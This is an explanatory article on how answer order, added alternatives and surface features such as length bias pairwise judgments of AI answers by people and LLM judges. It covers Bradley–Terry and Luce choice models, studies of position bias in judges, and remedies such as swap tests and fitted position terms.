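# Decoy, compromise and position effects in pairwise judgments of AI outputs

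## What a pairwise judgment of AI answers is taken to measure

A pairwise judgment is a verdict on which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Developers of large language models collect these verdicts from people and other language models because much of what makes an answer good, such as clarity or tact, cannot be checked with a formula. They use the verdicts to train new models and rank existing ones.

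Each verdict is usually treated as a noisy measurement of a preference that the judge already holds. If so, the verdict should depend only on the two answers. A context effect is a change in the verdict caused by the presentation (which answer comes first, which other answers are shown, how the question is worded) while the two answers stay the same.

### From the screen to the record

An annotator is a person who compares or rates AI answers, often for pay. The annotator sees a conversation ending in a prompt, with two candidate answers below it, and marks a preference on a scale. Lambert (2025) describes two such scales in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. One has five points, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". The other, from Anthropic's early work, has eight points and no tie. Anthropic then reduced the eight points to a binary label, chosen or rejected,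 which removed the strength of the annotator's preference from the training signal. Lambert points out that "chosen" means better than the alternatives on the screen, not correct, since every answer shown may be wrong.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference data and use it to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Finally, they have the language model write many answers, score each one with the reward model instead of asking an annotator to judge it, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

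Some "pairwise" records come from longer rankings. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labelers ranked four to nine answers at a time, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine yielded 36 pairs. The split loses no information only if how a labeler orders two answers does not depend on the other answers in the ranking.

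A language model that does the annotator's job is called an LLM judge. Some LLM judges score one answer at a time, while others compare two, and *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) treats these as the two usual formats. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), for example, researchers tested whether their training method had damaged a model's writing. They showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the old and new models' answers to 999 prompts, side by side and in random order, and asked it to pick the better answer in each pair for accuracy, completeness, clarity and specificity. The new model won 508 times and the old one 491, and from these counts alone the researchers concluded that general quality had not dropped.

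Developers can also train a language model directly on the judgments, without a reward model. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) had an LLM judge compare each of 382 pairs twice and kept the 307 on which the judge's two verdicts agreed. It used most of these as chosen and rejected examples to train the language model and held back the rest for testing.

Leaderboards also use these verdicts to rank models. On Arena, a public website formerly named Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes. The site then reveals the models' names, and only votes cast before the reveal count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, to appear on the leaderboard.

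### The Bradley–Terry model

Arena's ranking and most reward models rest on the same formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give answer A the score a and answer B the score b. Then

P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

or, put another way, the log-odds that A beats B equal a − b. (The odds are the chance that A wins divided by the chance that B wins, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm.)

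Suppose A, B and C have scores of 1.0, 0.5 and 0. A beats B 62.2% of the time, and B beats C at the same rate, because both gaps are 0.5. The gap between A and C is 1.0, so A beats C 73.1% of the time. This last figure can be calculated without comparing A with C, because the odds of A over B (1.65) multiplied by the odds of B over C (also 1.65) give the odds of A over C (2.72). Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, call this the product rule. It is a strong assumption, because the three win rates could in principle take any values, but here the scores determine all of them.

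Training a reward model means choosing scores that make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. For each pair, the training program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the winner. If the model scores A half a point above B, the penalty is 0.47 if the annotator chose A and 0.97 if the annotator chose B. In the second case, the program moves the two scores closer together. Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding ten to every score changes no win rate, which is one reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as a proxy and not as "an absolute measurement device".

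An ordinary reward model receives only the prompt and one answer, with no information about which answer came first, what else was on the screen or how the instructions were worded. If any of these affected the verdict, the effect must end up either in the answer's score or in the unexplained remainder. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the formula: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, only the difference between two numbers matters, and pairs are independent, with no annotator effects. It adds that these assumptions often fail in practice.

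### Adding a third option

The Bradley–Terry formula covers two options. The general version comes from a condition that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in the late 1950s for choices from sets of any size. The choice set is all the answers shown together. Under Luce's choice axiom, the chance of choosing A from a large choice set equals the chance that the chosen answer is in a smaller subset containing A, times the chance of choosing A when only that subset is shown.

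Suppose annotators who see only answers A and B choose A 60% of the time. A third answer, C, is then added and gets 20% of choices. Under Luce's axiom, A gets 60% of the remaining 80%, which is 48%, and B gets 32%, so the odds of A against B stay at 3 to 2. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2020) states the general result that the axiom holds exactly when the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Luce thought of his axiom as a standard of rational choice under uncertainty.

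Luce also proved that if the axiom holds, and each option has some chance against every other, then every option has a score, and its share of choices is e raised to that score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over the whole choice set. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. With the earlier scores of 1.0, 0.5 and 0, a three-way choice would split 50.7%, 30.7% and 18.6%, and the odds of A over B would still be 1.65. However, pairwise choices can fit the Bradley–Terry formula even if the axiom fails for larger choice sets. As Bakshi and colleagues note, votes on two answers at a time can test the product rule, but they cannot show whether the odds would stay the same if a third answer were added.

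Regularity is a weaker condition. Caliari and Petri (2025), in *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload*, credit it to Block and Marschak (1960) and define it as requiring that adding an option never raises the chance of choosing an option that was already there. The invented percentages below show how the two conditions differ.

| Choice set | A | B | C | Odds of A to B | Independence | Regularity |
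|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 60% | 40% | – | 1.5 | – | – |
| C takes from both in proportion | 48% | 32% | 20% | 1.5 | holds | holds |
| C takes only from A | 40% | 40% | 20% | 1.0 | fails | holds |
| C takes from B and lifts A | 66% | 29% | 5% | 2.3 | fails | fails |

If independence holds, adding an option shrinks every existing share by the same factor. No share can grow, so regularity holds too, and any violation of regularity also violates independence. But independence can fail while regularity holds. In the row where C takes share only from A, the odds between A and B change although neither share grows. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025) gives the same one-way relation.

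The weaker condition, regularity, matters because so many kinds of chooser satisfy it. In what economists call a random utility model, annotators' tastes can change from minute to minute, so each time they draw a new ranking at random and pick the top answer. Whenever A ranks first among all three answers, it also ranks above B when only those two are offered, so adding C can never make A more likely to be chosen. These annotators satisfy regularity however much their tastes vary, provided that the set of answers does not influence which ranking they draw. Changing tastes therefore make a violation of regularity much harder to explain than a shift in the odds.

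An annotator who breaks either condition is not necessarily making a mistake. For example, a third answer may give a different date for an event, leading the annotator to recheck A and B and change the verdict between them. The new verdict is better informed, but a reward model that scores each answer separately cannot represent the reason for the change.

### The fixed-preference reading as four conditions

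Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, spell out what RLHF takes for granted about its data. Each annotator has a preference about the answers, the task captures it, and where annotators disagree, aggregating their responses recovers the true signal. None of this is directly observable. But if a fixed preference does produce the verdicts, apart from noise, four things should follow for any answers A and B:

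- Order: A's chance of beating B is the same whether A appears first or second.
- Other options: the odds of A against B are the same whatever else is in the choice set.
- Wording: A's chance is the same under any two wordings of the question that mean the same thing.
- Occasion: A's chance is the same when the question comes again later, and the verdicts on different occasions differ only through noise that is independent from one to the next.

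Each condition can be tested by experiment. In the swap test, the judge sees the same pair in both orders, and the same answer should win both times. An experimenter can also add a third answer, rephrase the instructions, or repeat the question a week later. Ghafouri and colleagues propose tests of consistency across time, wording and order, and across different items that involve the same value. The condition on other options is known in the theory of choice as independence of irrelevant alternatives.

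Passing all four tests would not show what an annotator's verdicts measure. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of one annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" and another who reads it as "emotionally supportive". Both are consistent, but their data mix two different quantities under one name. An annotator who decides by tossing a fair coin has no preference but also passes, because the chance of choosing either answer is 50% under every order and wording. Failure is more informative, because an annotator whose verdict reverses with the order of the answers has given no verdict that is independent of that order. Ghafouri and colleagues think stable preferences probably lie behind the verdicts when one answer is clearly better, and that problems arise mainly with ambiguous or value-laden questions.

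### Noise, bias and context effects

Random noise in preference data averages out over many votes, unlike some other problems that are also commonly called "noise". It is variation between verdicts that has nothing to do with the answers or their presentation, such as a slip of attention or a close call that could have gone either way. If A's true chance of winning is 60%, A's share of a hundred independent votes will typically be within about five percentage points of that, and its share of ten thousand within half a point.

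That claim depends heavily on the comparisons being independent. The InstructGPT researchers found that comparisons from a single ranking task were strongly correlated. When they shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. The 36 pairs from one person's ranking of nine answers therefore provide much less information than 36 independent judgments.

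A constant bias favors or penalizes the same answer wherever and however it appears. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions labelers who reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Such labelers can satisfy all four conditions, since the confident answer wins in either order and on any day. Collecting more votes from the same people makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias. Calling this preference a bias makes sense if the aim is to find out which answers are true, but not if the aim is to find out what these labelers like, because then the preference is what is being measured.

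A context effect violates the conditions, and whether extra votes help depends on how the experimenter collects them. If A wins 70% of the time when it is shown first and 50% when it is shown second, a million votes with A always first will give a very precise 70%. Half a million votes in each order will give 60%, which is a sensible summary if the advantage of being first is a nuisance and is equally strong for both answers. Balancing the order can therefore cancel its effect in the average, though the order still affects each vote. Balancing helps less with the effect of a third answer, because a choice set, unlike an order, has no opposite that would cancel its effect. Averaging over many possible third answers gives a figure that depends on which ones the experimenter picked.

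One can reasonably defend current practice because the Bradley–Terry model does not require consistent annotators. If someone prefers A in 75% of contexts, that can be treated as a weak preference for A and used for training. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this when the variation comes from weighing legitimate considerations differently on different occasions. They reject it when the variation follows the order or surface wording, which a model ought not to learn, and when the annotator had no preference before being asked. The disagreement is partly about whether people already have a preference before the question or form one while answering it, which is called a *constructed preference*.

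A position effect is a change in the verdict caused by where an answer appears, and a framing effect is a change caused by rewording the same question or content. Three other effects can occur when a third answer joins a pair. In the similarity effect, the new answer takes choices mainly from the answer it resembles, which matters for near-copies such as two versions of one model. In the decoy effect, also known as the attraction effect, one of the original answers gains because the new answer is worse than it in every respect, but not worse than the other original answer in every respect. In the compromise effect, an answer gains because the new one makes it the middle option. Length and tone are a borderline case. They belong to the answers, so a preference for long or confident answers is strictly a constant bias, but they can sway a verdict without changing what the answer tells the reader.

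## The order in which two answers are shown

When a judge compares two answers, one has to come first. For a person, the first answer is usually the one on the left or at the top of the screen, and for an LLM judge it is the one that appears earlier in the prompt. If A beats B more often in one position than in the other, the judgments have a position effect.

### The position term

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that A beats B equal the gap between their scores. Call this gap d. The simplest way to include a position effect is to add a number b, the position term, to the log-odds of whichever answer comes first. (From here on, b no longer stands for the score of answer B.) This gives two equations:

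- A comes first: log-odds that A wins = d + b
- A comes second: log-odds that A wins = d − b

A positive b favors the answer shown first, and a negative b favors the one shown second. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, fit such a term to each of 21 LLM judges. They trace the idea to 1970s statistical work on paired comparisons.

Suppose A's advantage over the other answer is d = 0.5 and the position effect is b = 1, both in log-odds. Without the position effect, A would win 62% of the time. With it, A wins 82% of comparisons when it comes first (log-odds of 1.5) but only 38% when it comes second (log-odds of −0.5), even though the judge scores A as the better answer.

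The table repeats the calculation for other gaps. A reversal occurs when the two verdicts of a swap test have different winners. The last two columns give the chance of a reversal with and without a position effect, assuming the two verdicts are independent.

| Score gap d | A wins when first (b = 1) | A wins when second (b = 1) | Reversals, b = 1 | Reversals, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 61% | 50% |
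| 0.5 | 82% | 38% | 58% | 47% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 50% | 39% |
| 2 | 95% | 73% | 29% | 21% |
| 3 | 98% | 88% | 13% | 9% |

The position term is the same in every row, but it affects the verdict more when the answers are closer in quality. Moving A from second place to first raises its win rate by 46 percentage points when the answers are equally good, but by only 10 points when the quality gap is 3. A judge with a constant position bias will therefore look fairly reliable on easy pairs and unreliable on close ones.

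### What chance alone can do in a swap test

A judge with no position effect can still fail a swap test by chance. Suppose answer A wins with probability p in either position. The two verdicts disagree if A wins the first comparison and B the second, or the other way round. Each case has probability p(1 − p), so the chance of a reversal is 2p(1 − p). This reaches its maximum of one half when p is one half. The average reversal rate across pairs with different values of p therefore cannot exceed one half either.

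Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, use this ceiling as a test. If a judge reverses on more than half of the pairs, and the sample is large enough to rule out luck, independent noise alone cannot explain the reversals, so the order must be affecting the verdicts. A rate below half is inconclusive, since even a judge with b = 1 in the table reverses on only 29% of pairs with a gap of 2. For any single pair, the rate exceeds one half only if the position term is larger than the score gap.

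The ceiling also depends on the judge having to choose one of the two answers. If ties are allowed, noise alone can make the two verdicts differ up to two thirds of the time.

The direction of the reversals is a more sensitive sign of position bias than their total rate. In some reversals, whichever answer is shown first wins both times, and in others, whichever is shown second does. Noise alone produces the two kinds equally often, since each has probability p(1 − p). With a position term b, the ratio of first-place to second-place reversals is e^(2b), whatever the score gap d, because subtracting d − b from d + b leaves 2b. If the first place wins twice on 30 pairs and the second place wins twice on 10, the estimate of b is half the natural logarithm of 3, or about 0.55. This comparison can reveal position bias even in a judge whose total reversal rate is well below half.

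### Stability, consistency and fairness

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, ran one of the largest studies of how answer order affects LLM judges, with 15 judges and over 150,000 judgments. The answers came from about 40 models and covered 22 kinds of task from MT-Bench, which has general questions on subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding, and DevBench, which has software development tasks. The researchers paired each model's answer with one from a fixed baseline, asked the judges for a verdict in both orders, and reported three measures.

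- Repetition stability asks whether the judge gives the same verdict to an identical prompt. For each prompt, it is the share of trials that gave the most common verdict, averaged over all prompts.
- Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict survives the swap.
- Preference fairness gives the direction of the inconsistent verdicts, from −1 (always the first place) through 0 (no lean) to 1 (always the second place). The published formula looks complicated, but it reduces to the share of pairs that lean to the second place minus the share that lean to the first.

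Repetition stability is easy to misread. Shi and colleagues asked each question three times, and on MT-Bench the judge had only two options, so at least two of the three verdicts always agreed. Even a judge that tossed a coin would score 0.75 on average. In this setup, the chance that two identical prompts get different verdicts is twice the difference between the stability score and 1. A stability of 0.97 therefore means that about 6% of swap tests would show a reversal from noise alone.

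The table applies this conversion to six of the judges. The "expected" column comes from the conversion, and the other figures come from Shi and colleagues.

| Judge | Repetition stability, MT-Bench | Reversals expected from noise | Reversals observed | Fairness, MT-Bench | Fairness, DevBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 6% | 18% | 0.02 | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 8% | 18% | 0.01 | 0.22 |
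| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 8% | 20% | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | about 0% | 24% | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.96 | 8% | 30% | 0.06 | −0.02 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 | 22% | 43% | 0.18 | 0.75 |

All six judges reversed their choices more often than noise would explain, though none exceeded the 50% ceiling on MT-Bench. The comparison is rough because the stability figures come from far fewer prompts than the reversal rates, but the difference is large for most judges.

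Results for GPT-3.5 Turbo show why consistency and fairness need separate measures. It changed its verdict on 30% of the MT-Bench pairs when the answers were swapped, but it favored the second position by only six points on average, because it favored the first position on some pairs and the second on others. A single position term would capture that small average preference but miss most of the inconsistency.

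### Newer judges and larger effects

These judges date from 2023 and 2024, but newer models are not reliably less affected by the order of the answers. Some of the largest recorded effects come from studies published in 2026.

Awuni and colleagues used four families of open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) as judges: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family judged every pairing of the four families' answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgments. Swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. The rate was 78.8% for Gemma, 53.4% for Yi, 47.3% for Llama and 42.1% for Qwen.

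Gemma's reversal rate is far above the ceiling. If Gemma ignored the content and picked the first answer with a fixed probability, that probability would have to be about 88% to produce so many reversals. Yi's excess is much less certain. It is a little over two standard errors, and that figure doesn't allow for six pairs sharing each prompt. Llama and Qwen fall below the ceiling, so their reversals could come from noise, a milder position effect, or both.

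Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) controlled for length in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. Four models each summarized 200 science articles from *The Guardian*, and a program sent drafts back for revision until nearly every summary was close to a tenth of its article's length. Four judges then compared the summaries in both orders and had to choose a winner. The prompt put the article either before or after the two summaries, and each combination of judge and layout covered 1,200 pairs. Reversal rates ran from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek V3.1.

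Their counts also show the direction, and half the logarithm of the ratio gives an approximate b for each judge and layout.

| Judge | Layout | First place won twice | Second place won twice | Approximate b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Article first | 52.3% | 1.0% | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Summaries first | 7.2% | 25.5% | −0.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | Article first | 10.7% | 17.3% | −0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | Summaries first | 10.2% | 35.8% | −0.6 |
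| GPT-5 mini | Article first | 15.4% | 11.7% | 0.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | Summaries first | 8.4% | 40.2% | −0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Article first | 19.3% | 5.9% | 0.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Summaries first | 11.3% | 12.3% | 0.0 |

The values of b are approximate because the formula assumes independent noise in each verdict. Zarei and colleagues set the models to give their most probable output every time, which removes much of that noise, so the sign of each b is more reliable than its size.

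In a third study, *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) estimated b directly. They had three judges compare news summaries from the SummEval dataset in both orders, and fitted a separate position term to each judge. On the scale used here, which doubles their figures, the terms were −0.22 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, −1.14 for GPT-4o mini and −4.70 for Claude Haiku 4.5. DeepSeek's uncertainty band included zero. With these terms, if two answers were equally good, the second would win about 55%, 76% and 99% of the time.

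Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the summary shown second in both orders on 794 pairs, and the summary shown first in both orders on only one pair. For GPT-4o mini the counts were 273 and 27, and their ratio gives b = −1.16, almost exactly the fitted value. Claude Haiku 4.5 was also among the five most order-sensitive of the 21 judges that Cai and colleagues tested on other data, so its result with the summaries is probably not specific to one prompt.

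The rates in these studies are hard to compare because each study used a different mix of easy and close pairs. Many of the newer judges are also small or inexpensive models, and the strongest models may behave differently.

Two sets of figures from 2023 are often cited but are now mainly of historical interest. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of pairs and favored the first answer on 30%. They had made the test deliberately hard by having one model write both answers. In *RLAIF*, Lee and colleagues swapped the order of the answers and found that the largest version of Google's PaLM 2 chose the same position both times on 18% of pairs, while the smallest did so on 56%.

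### Which place wins

Neither the first nor the second answer has a general advantage. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4o favored the first answer on both MT-Bench and DevBench, while Claude 3 Haiku favored the second on both. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no preference on MT-Bench, but on DevBench GPT-4 favored the first answer and Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly favored the second. The direction of the bias can therefore depend on the task as well as the judge, and a correction estimated on one kind of task may be wrong for another.

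Prompt layout also affects which position a judge favors. In seven of the eight settings that Zarei and colleagues tested, the judge favored the summary next to the article, which was the first summary when the article came first and the second when it came last. DeepSeek V3.1 switched from an overwhelming preference for the first summary to a clear preference for the second. GPT-4o mini was the exception, as it leaned toward the second summary in both layouts.

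Some effect of order is unsurprising given how language models work. Most of them process text in one direction, so how they process each word can depend only on the words before it. A model comparing two answers therefore processes the first without any information about the second, but can use the first when it processes the second. This explains why the two positions are not equivalent, but not why some judges favor the first answer and others the second.

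Earlier research cited by Zarei and colleagues found that models give extra weight to earlier text, and that they make best use of information near the start or end of a long prompt. Neither pattern fits the results for summaries. Judges sometimes favored the earlier summary and sometimes the later one, and in every setting but one the favored summary was in the middle, between the article and the other summary. Judges may find it easier to check a summary against nearby text, but this is a guess. The explanation also cannot hold generally, because Shi and colleagues put the question before both answers in their prompts, and several judges still preferred the answer further from the question.

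Shi and colleagues found only a very weak link between position effects and the length of the question, the answers or the whole prompt. The identity of the judge, the type of task and the models being compared were much better predictors.

### Close calls

Several studies report that the order of the answers determines more verdicts when the answers are closer in quality. A model with a constant position term predicts this pattern, as the first table shows. However, some of the evidence is weaker than it looks.

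Shi and colleagues found that position consistency rose steadily with the quality gap between the two models being compared. They measured the gap by how far a model's win rate was from 50%, and counted every inconsistent verdict as half a win for each side. A large measured gap is therefore impossible without high consistency. If a judge reverses on 60% of pairs, for example, those pairs all count as ties, and the win rate cannot be more than 20 points from 50%. The relationship may well be real, but this way of measuring the gap would produce some correlation even if reversals had nothing to do with quality.

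Zarei and colleagues tested whether reversals happen on the hardest pairs by measuring how similar the two summaries in each pair were. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the average similarity was almost the same for reversed pairs (0.876) and consistent ones (0.868). The researchers concluded that a judge falls back on position when it has to choose and finds little difference in quality. Similarity is an imperfect test of this, since two summaries can cover different facts and still be equally good.

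Their breakdown by criterion supports the fallback explanation somewhat better. When judges could declare a tie and wrote an analysis before each verdict, their verdicts differed between the two orders on a median of 43% of pairs for informativeness and 4% for fluency. For fluency, they often declared a tie in both orders. For informativeness, they had to decide which facts mattered more, and they more often picked a winner in one order that they did not pick in the other.

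The most direct evidence comes from *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, in which Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments with different returns and risks. For some of the models, they could read the internal scores behind each choice, which show changes in the strength of a preference even when the choice stays the same. Moving an option to another place in the list could change its score, but the models' ranking of the options remained fairly stable, and the choice itself changed only when the model was nearly indifferent. This is how an additive position term should behave, although choosing an investment is a much simpler task than judging two long answers.

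### Order within a scoring scale

An LLM judge that scores one answer at a time can still have a position effect. Many developers give the judge a rubric, which is a list of possible scores with a description of each, and the order of that list can affect which score the judge picks.

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six open-weight judges favored certain places in a list of scores, using four datasets. The judges saw a five-point scale in ten different orders, with each score appearing in each place twice. A judge that paid attention only to the score descriptions would therefore choose each place 20% of the time. As with pairs of answers, the favored place depended on the judge. On SummEval, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first place 27.8% of the time, while Gemma 3 27B chose the last place 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%. GPT-OSS-120B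 stayed close to 20% throughout.

The effect persisted with scales of two, three and nine points. When a prompt asked for scores on several criteria at once, such as coherence and relevance, changing the order of the criteria also changed the scores.

When Xu and colleagues used the scores to pick the best of several answers to the same prompt, changing the order of the rubric changed the winner on 15% to 41% of prompts. Switching from pairwise comparison to scoring may therefore only move position effects to another part of the judge's prompt.

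Averaging over different orders helps some judges agree with human ratings. In 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, agreement was detectably better with ten orders per item than with ten repetitions of one fixed order. The gains were mostly confined to judges with a strong lean. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones, and among the judges that benefited, three orders gave roughly two thirds of the improvement from ten.

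### Order effects in people

The best-known demonstration of a position effect in people is a study described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. Shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had played any part.

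Position can affect a choice most when the goods are identical, so we can infer little from the size of this effect about people who compare two visibly different answers. The denials matter more for anyone who collects preference data, because they suggest that asking annotators whether the order influenced them will not reveal whether it did.

There is much less evidence on people who compare AI answers than on LLM judges. In HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset of human comparisons that NVIDIA published in 2024, annotators favored the second answer by 5.1 percentage points. If position were the only cause, b would be about −0.1. But the models were unevenly distributed between the two positions, and if stronger models wrote the second answer more often, that could produce the same preference without any position effect.

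Votes from Arena, the public voting site, suggest an even smaller lean. Among the Arena votes that Cai and colleagues used, 2,771 went to the answer labeled "a" and 2,659 to the answer labeled "b". If "a" is the left-hand answer, as it is on Arena's own page, the left side won 51.0% of the votes that named a winner, with a margin of error of about 1.3 points. If models also appear on each side at random, the average position term is unlikely to be much larger than 0.1 in either direction. By comparison, several LLM judges have terms of 0.6 or more.

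The average effect of order can be small even when order affects individual people. If half of the voters tend to favor the answer on the left and half the answer on the right, the totals for each side will be nearly equal even though order influences many of the votes. The totals also don't show whether order matters more when the two answers are close in quality.

A swap test would separate these possibilities, but it is harder to run on people than on language models. Someone who sees the same pair again a minute later may remember their first verdict. It is better to show A first to a random half of the annotators and B first to the other half, then compare A's win rate in the two groups. This measures the average effect for each pair without anyone having to judge the same pair twice. Measuring how much individuals differ would require many pairs per person, or a long delay before the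 second showing.

### What each remedy removes

The earlier example, with d = 0.5 and b = 1, shows how the common corrections differ. The true gap corresponds to a win rate of 62%.

| Procedure | A's win rate | Score gap it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Ask once, with A first | 82% | 1.5 |
| Ask once, with A second | 38% | −0.5 |
| Ask in both orders and count disagreement as a tie | 60% | 0.4 |
| Ask in both orders and keep only agreeing verdicts | 73% | 1.0 |
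| Average the log-odds from both orders | 62% | 0.5 |
| Fit a position term to all the data | 62% | 0.5 |

**Ties on disagreement.** The most common remedy is to ask in both orders and declare a tie if the winner changes. A judge that always picks the first answer then produces only ties. The procedure doubles the number of questions, and although the better answer still comes out ahead, its margin is too small. On average, the procedure gives the same result as averaging A's win rates in the two orders, and Cai and colleagues prove that this average is always closer to 50% than the win rate without a position effect.

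The ties also hide real preferences. Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges favor answers from their own model family. With reversed pairs counted as ties, a family's answers got 6.7 points more support from their own family's judge than from the others. Among pairs with consistent verdicts alone, the figure was 21.1 points. The researchers do not treat the second figure as the correct one, because judges with many reversals contribute few consistent pairs, so the two figures come from different mixtures of judges. But more than half of the pairs behind the first figure were counted as ties and so could not show a preference.

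**Keeping only agreeing verdicts.** Some developers discard pairs on which the judge picks different winners in the two orders, which is attractive for training data because the remaining labels look clean. If the noise in the two verdicts is independent, this removes the position term. It also doubles the score gap, because either answer must now win twice to count as the winner. In the example, A wins 73% of the remaining pairs instead of 62%. Close pairs are also discarded more often than easy ones, so the remaining data overstate how decisive the judge is.

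**Averaging log-odds.** The position term b enters the two log-odds with opposite signs. Their sum is (d + b) + (d − b) = 2d, and half of this is the score gap d. In the example, 1.5 and −0.5 add up to 1.0, so d = 0.5. Zhang and colleagues use the same identity to show that asking in both orders, unlike asking in only one, makes it possible to separate preference from position. The position term cancels even if b differs from pair to pair, because each sum involves only one pair's b.

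An experimenter cannot estimate log-odds from a single verdict. The estimate requires either the judge's internal probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide, or many repeated verdicts on the same pair.

Any two log-odds can be written as d + b and d − b, so the equations will fit every pair perfectly, whatever the judge is doing. The fit is therefore no evidence that d is a preference independent of the order. The value d could equally be the midpoint between the judge's different responses to two prompts.

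**Fitting a position term.** Cai and colleagues estimate a position term, b, for each judge together with all the models' scores. This pools information across pairs, so it works with one-word verdicts and does not require every pair to appear in both orders. For example, suppose a judge compares A with B, B with C and C with A, always seeing the first-named model's answer first. Adding the log-odds of choosing the first answer across the three comparisons cancels the differences in model scores and leaves 3b.

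If a developer always shows the new models' answers first and the old models' answers second, and never compares two models from the same group, no amount of data can separate a position effect from a difference in quality between the groups. The uneven placement in HelpSteer2-Preference raises a milder version of this problem.

In three human preference datasets, Cai and colleagues kept the verdicts from one order and only 5% of those from the other. They then added artificial judges that picked the first answer 90% of the time regardless of content. Methods that ignored order became much worse at predicting human votes, while the versions with a position term remained stable.

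A single term per judge still leaves out variation between pairs. Cai and colleagues simulated this by letting b differ from one pair to the next. As the variation grew, the estimated ranking's correlation with the true ranking fell from 0.97 to 0.93. This was still better than ignoring order or relying on the 800 simulated human votes alone. But the simulated variation had no pattern. If a judge's lean depends on the type of task, as it did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the errors may not average out.

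**Allowing ties and asking for reasons.** The remaining approach is to prevent the effect instead of correcting it afterward. Zarei and colleagues let their judges call two summaries equal. In six of eight settings, this change alone increased the share of pairs on which the verdicts differed between the two orders, partly because judges now declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other. DeepSeek V3.1 almost never declared a tie, yet with the article first its reversal rate rose from 53% to 70%.

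The researchers also had judges assess four criteria separately, write an analysis before each verdict, and declare a tie where they saw no difference. This full procedure did better than the original single question with a forced choice in seven settings and worse in one. Using separate criteria alone increased disagreement in most settings, but adding the analysis and the tie option then cut it by 44% to 65%.

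Most of the new consistency came from ties. Under the full procedure, judges called the summaries equal in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and picked the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29%. If the summaries were about equally good, a tie is more accurate than a forced choice. Zarei and colleagues collected no human verdicts, so their data cannot show whether people would also have called those pairs equal.

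None of these remedies makes a judge's preferences match people's. A judge that always prefers the longer answer passes every swap test, and correcting for order does not change that preference. Cai and colleagues therefore treat agreement with people as a separate problem. After removing the effect of order, they use a limited number of human votes to adjust the scores.

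## Length, tone and other surface features

An experimenter can swap the order of two answers without changing them, but can't make an answer longer without rewriting it. A consistent tendency to favor longer answers is therefore a constant bias rather than a context effect, and it may be a real preference.

Such a taste fits the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose every extra hundred words adds a fixed amount, γ (gamma), to an answer's log-odds of winning. The log-odds that A beats B are then

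quality gap + γ × (length of A − length of B, in hundreds of words)

An answer's length doesn't depend on which answer it is compared with, so this is the same as scoring each answer as its quality plus γ times its length. A reward model could therefore learn the preference without error.

### When a taste for length becomes a context effect

To separate length from content, an experimenter can rewrite an answer to give the same information in more words. If a judge prefers the longer version, better content cannot be the reason. That preference may be reasonable if the judge was asked which answer is more pleasant to read, but it is a mistake if the judge was asked only about accuracy and told to ignore length.

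Length becomes a context effect when its weight, γ, changes with the format of the question. For example, extra length might add 0.4 to the log-odds when a judge compares two answers side by side, but make no difference when the judge scores each answer alone. No single weight would then describe the judge's preference for length, and scores fitted to verdicts in one format would mispredict verdicts in the other.

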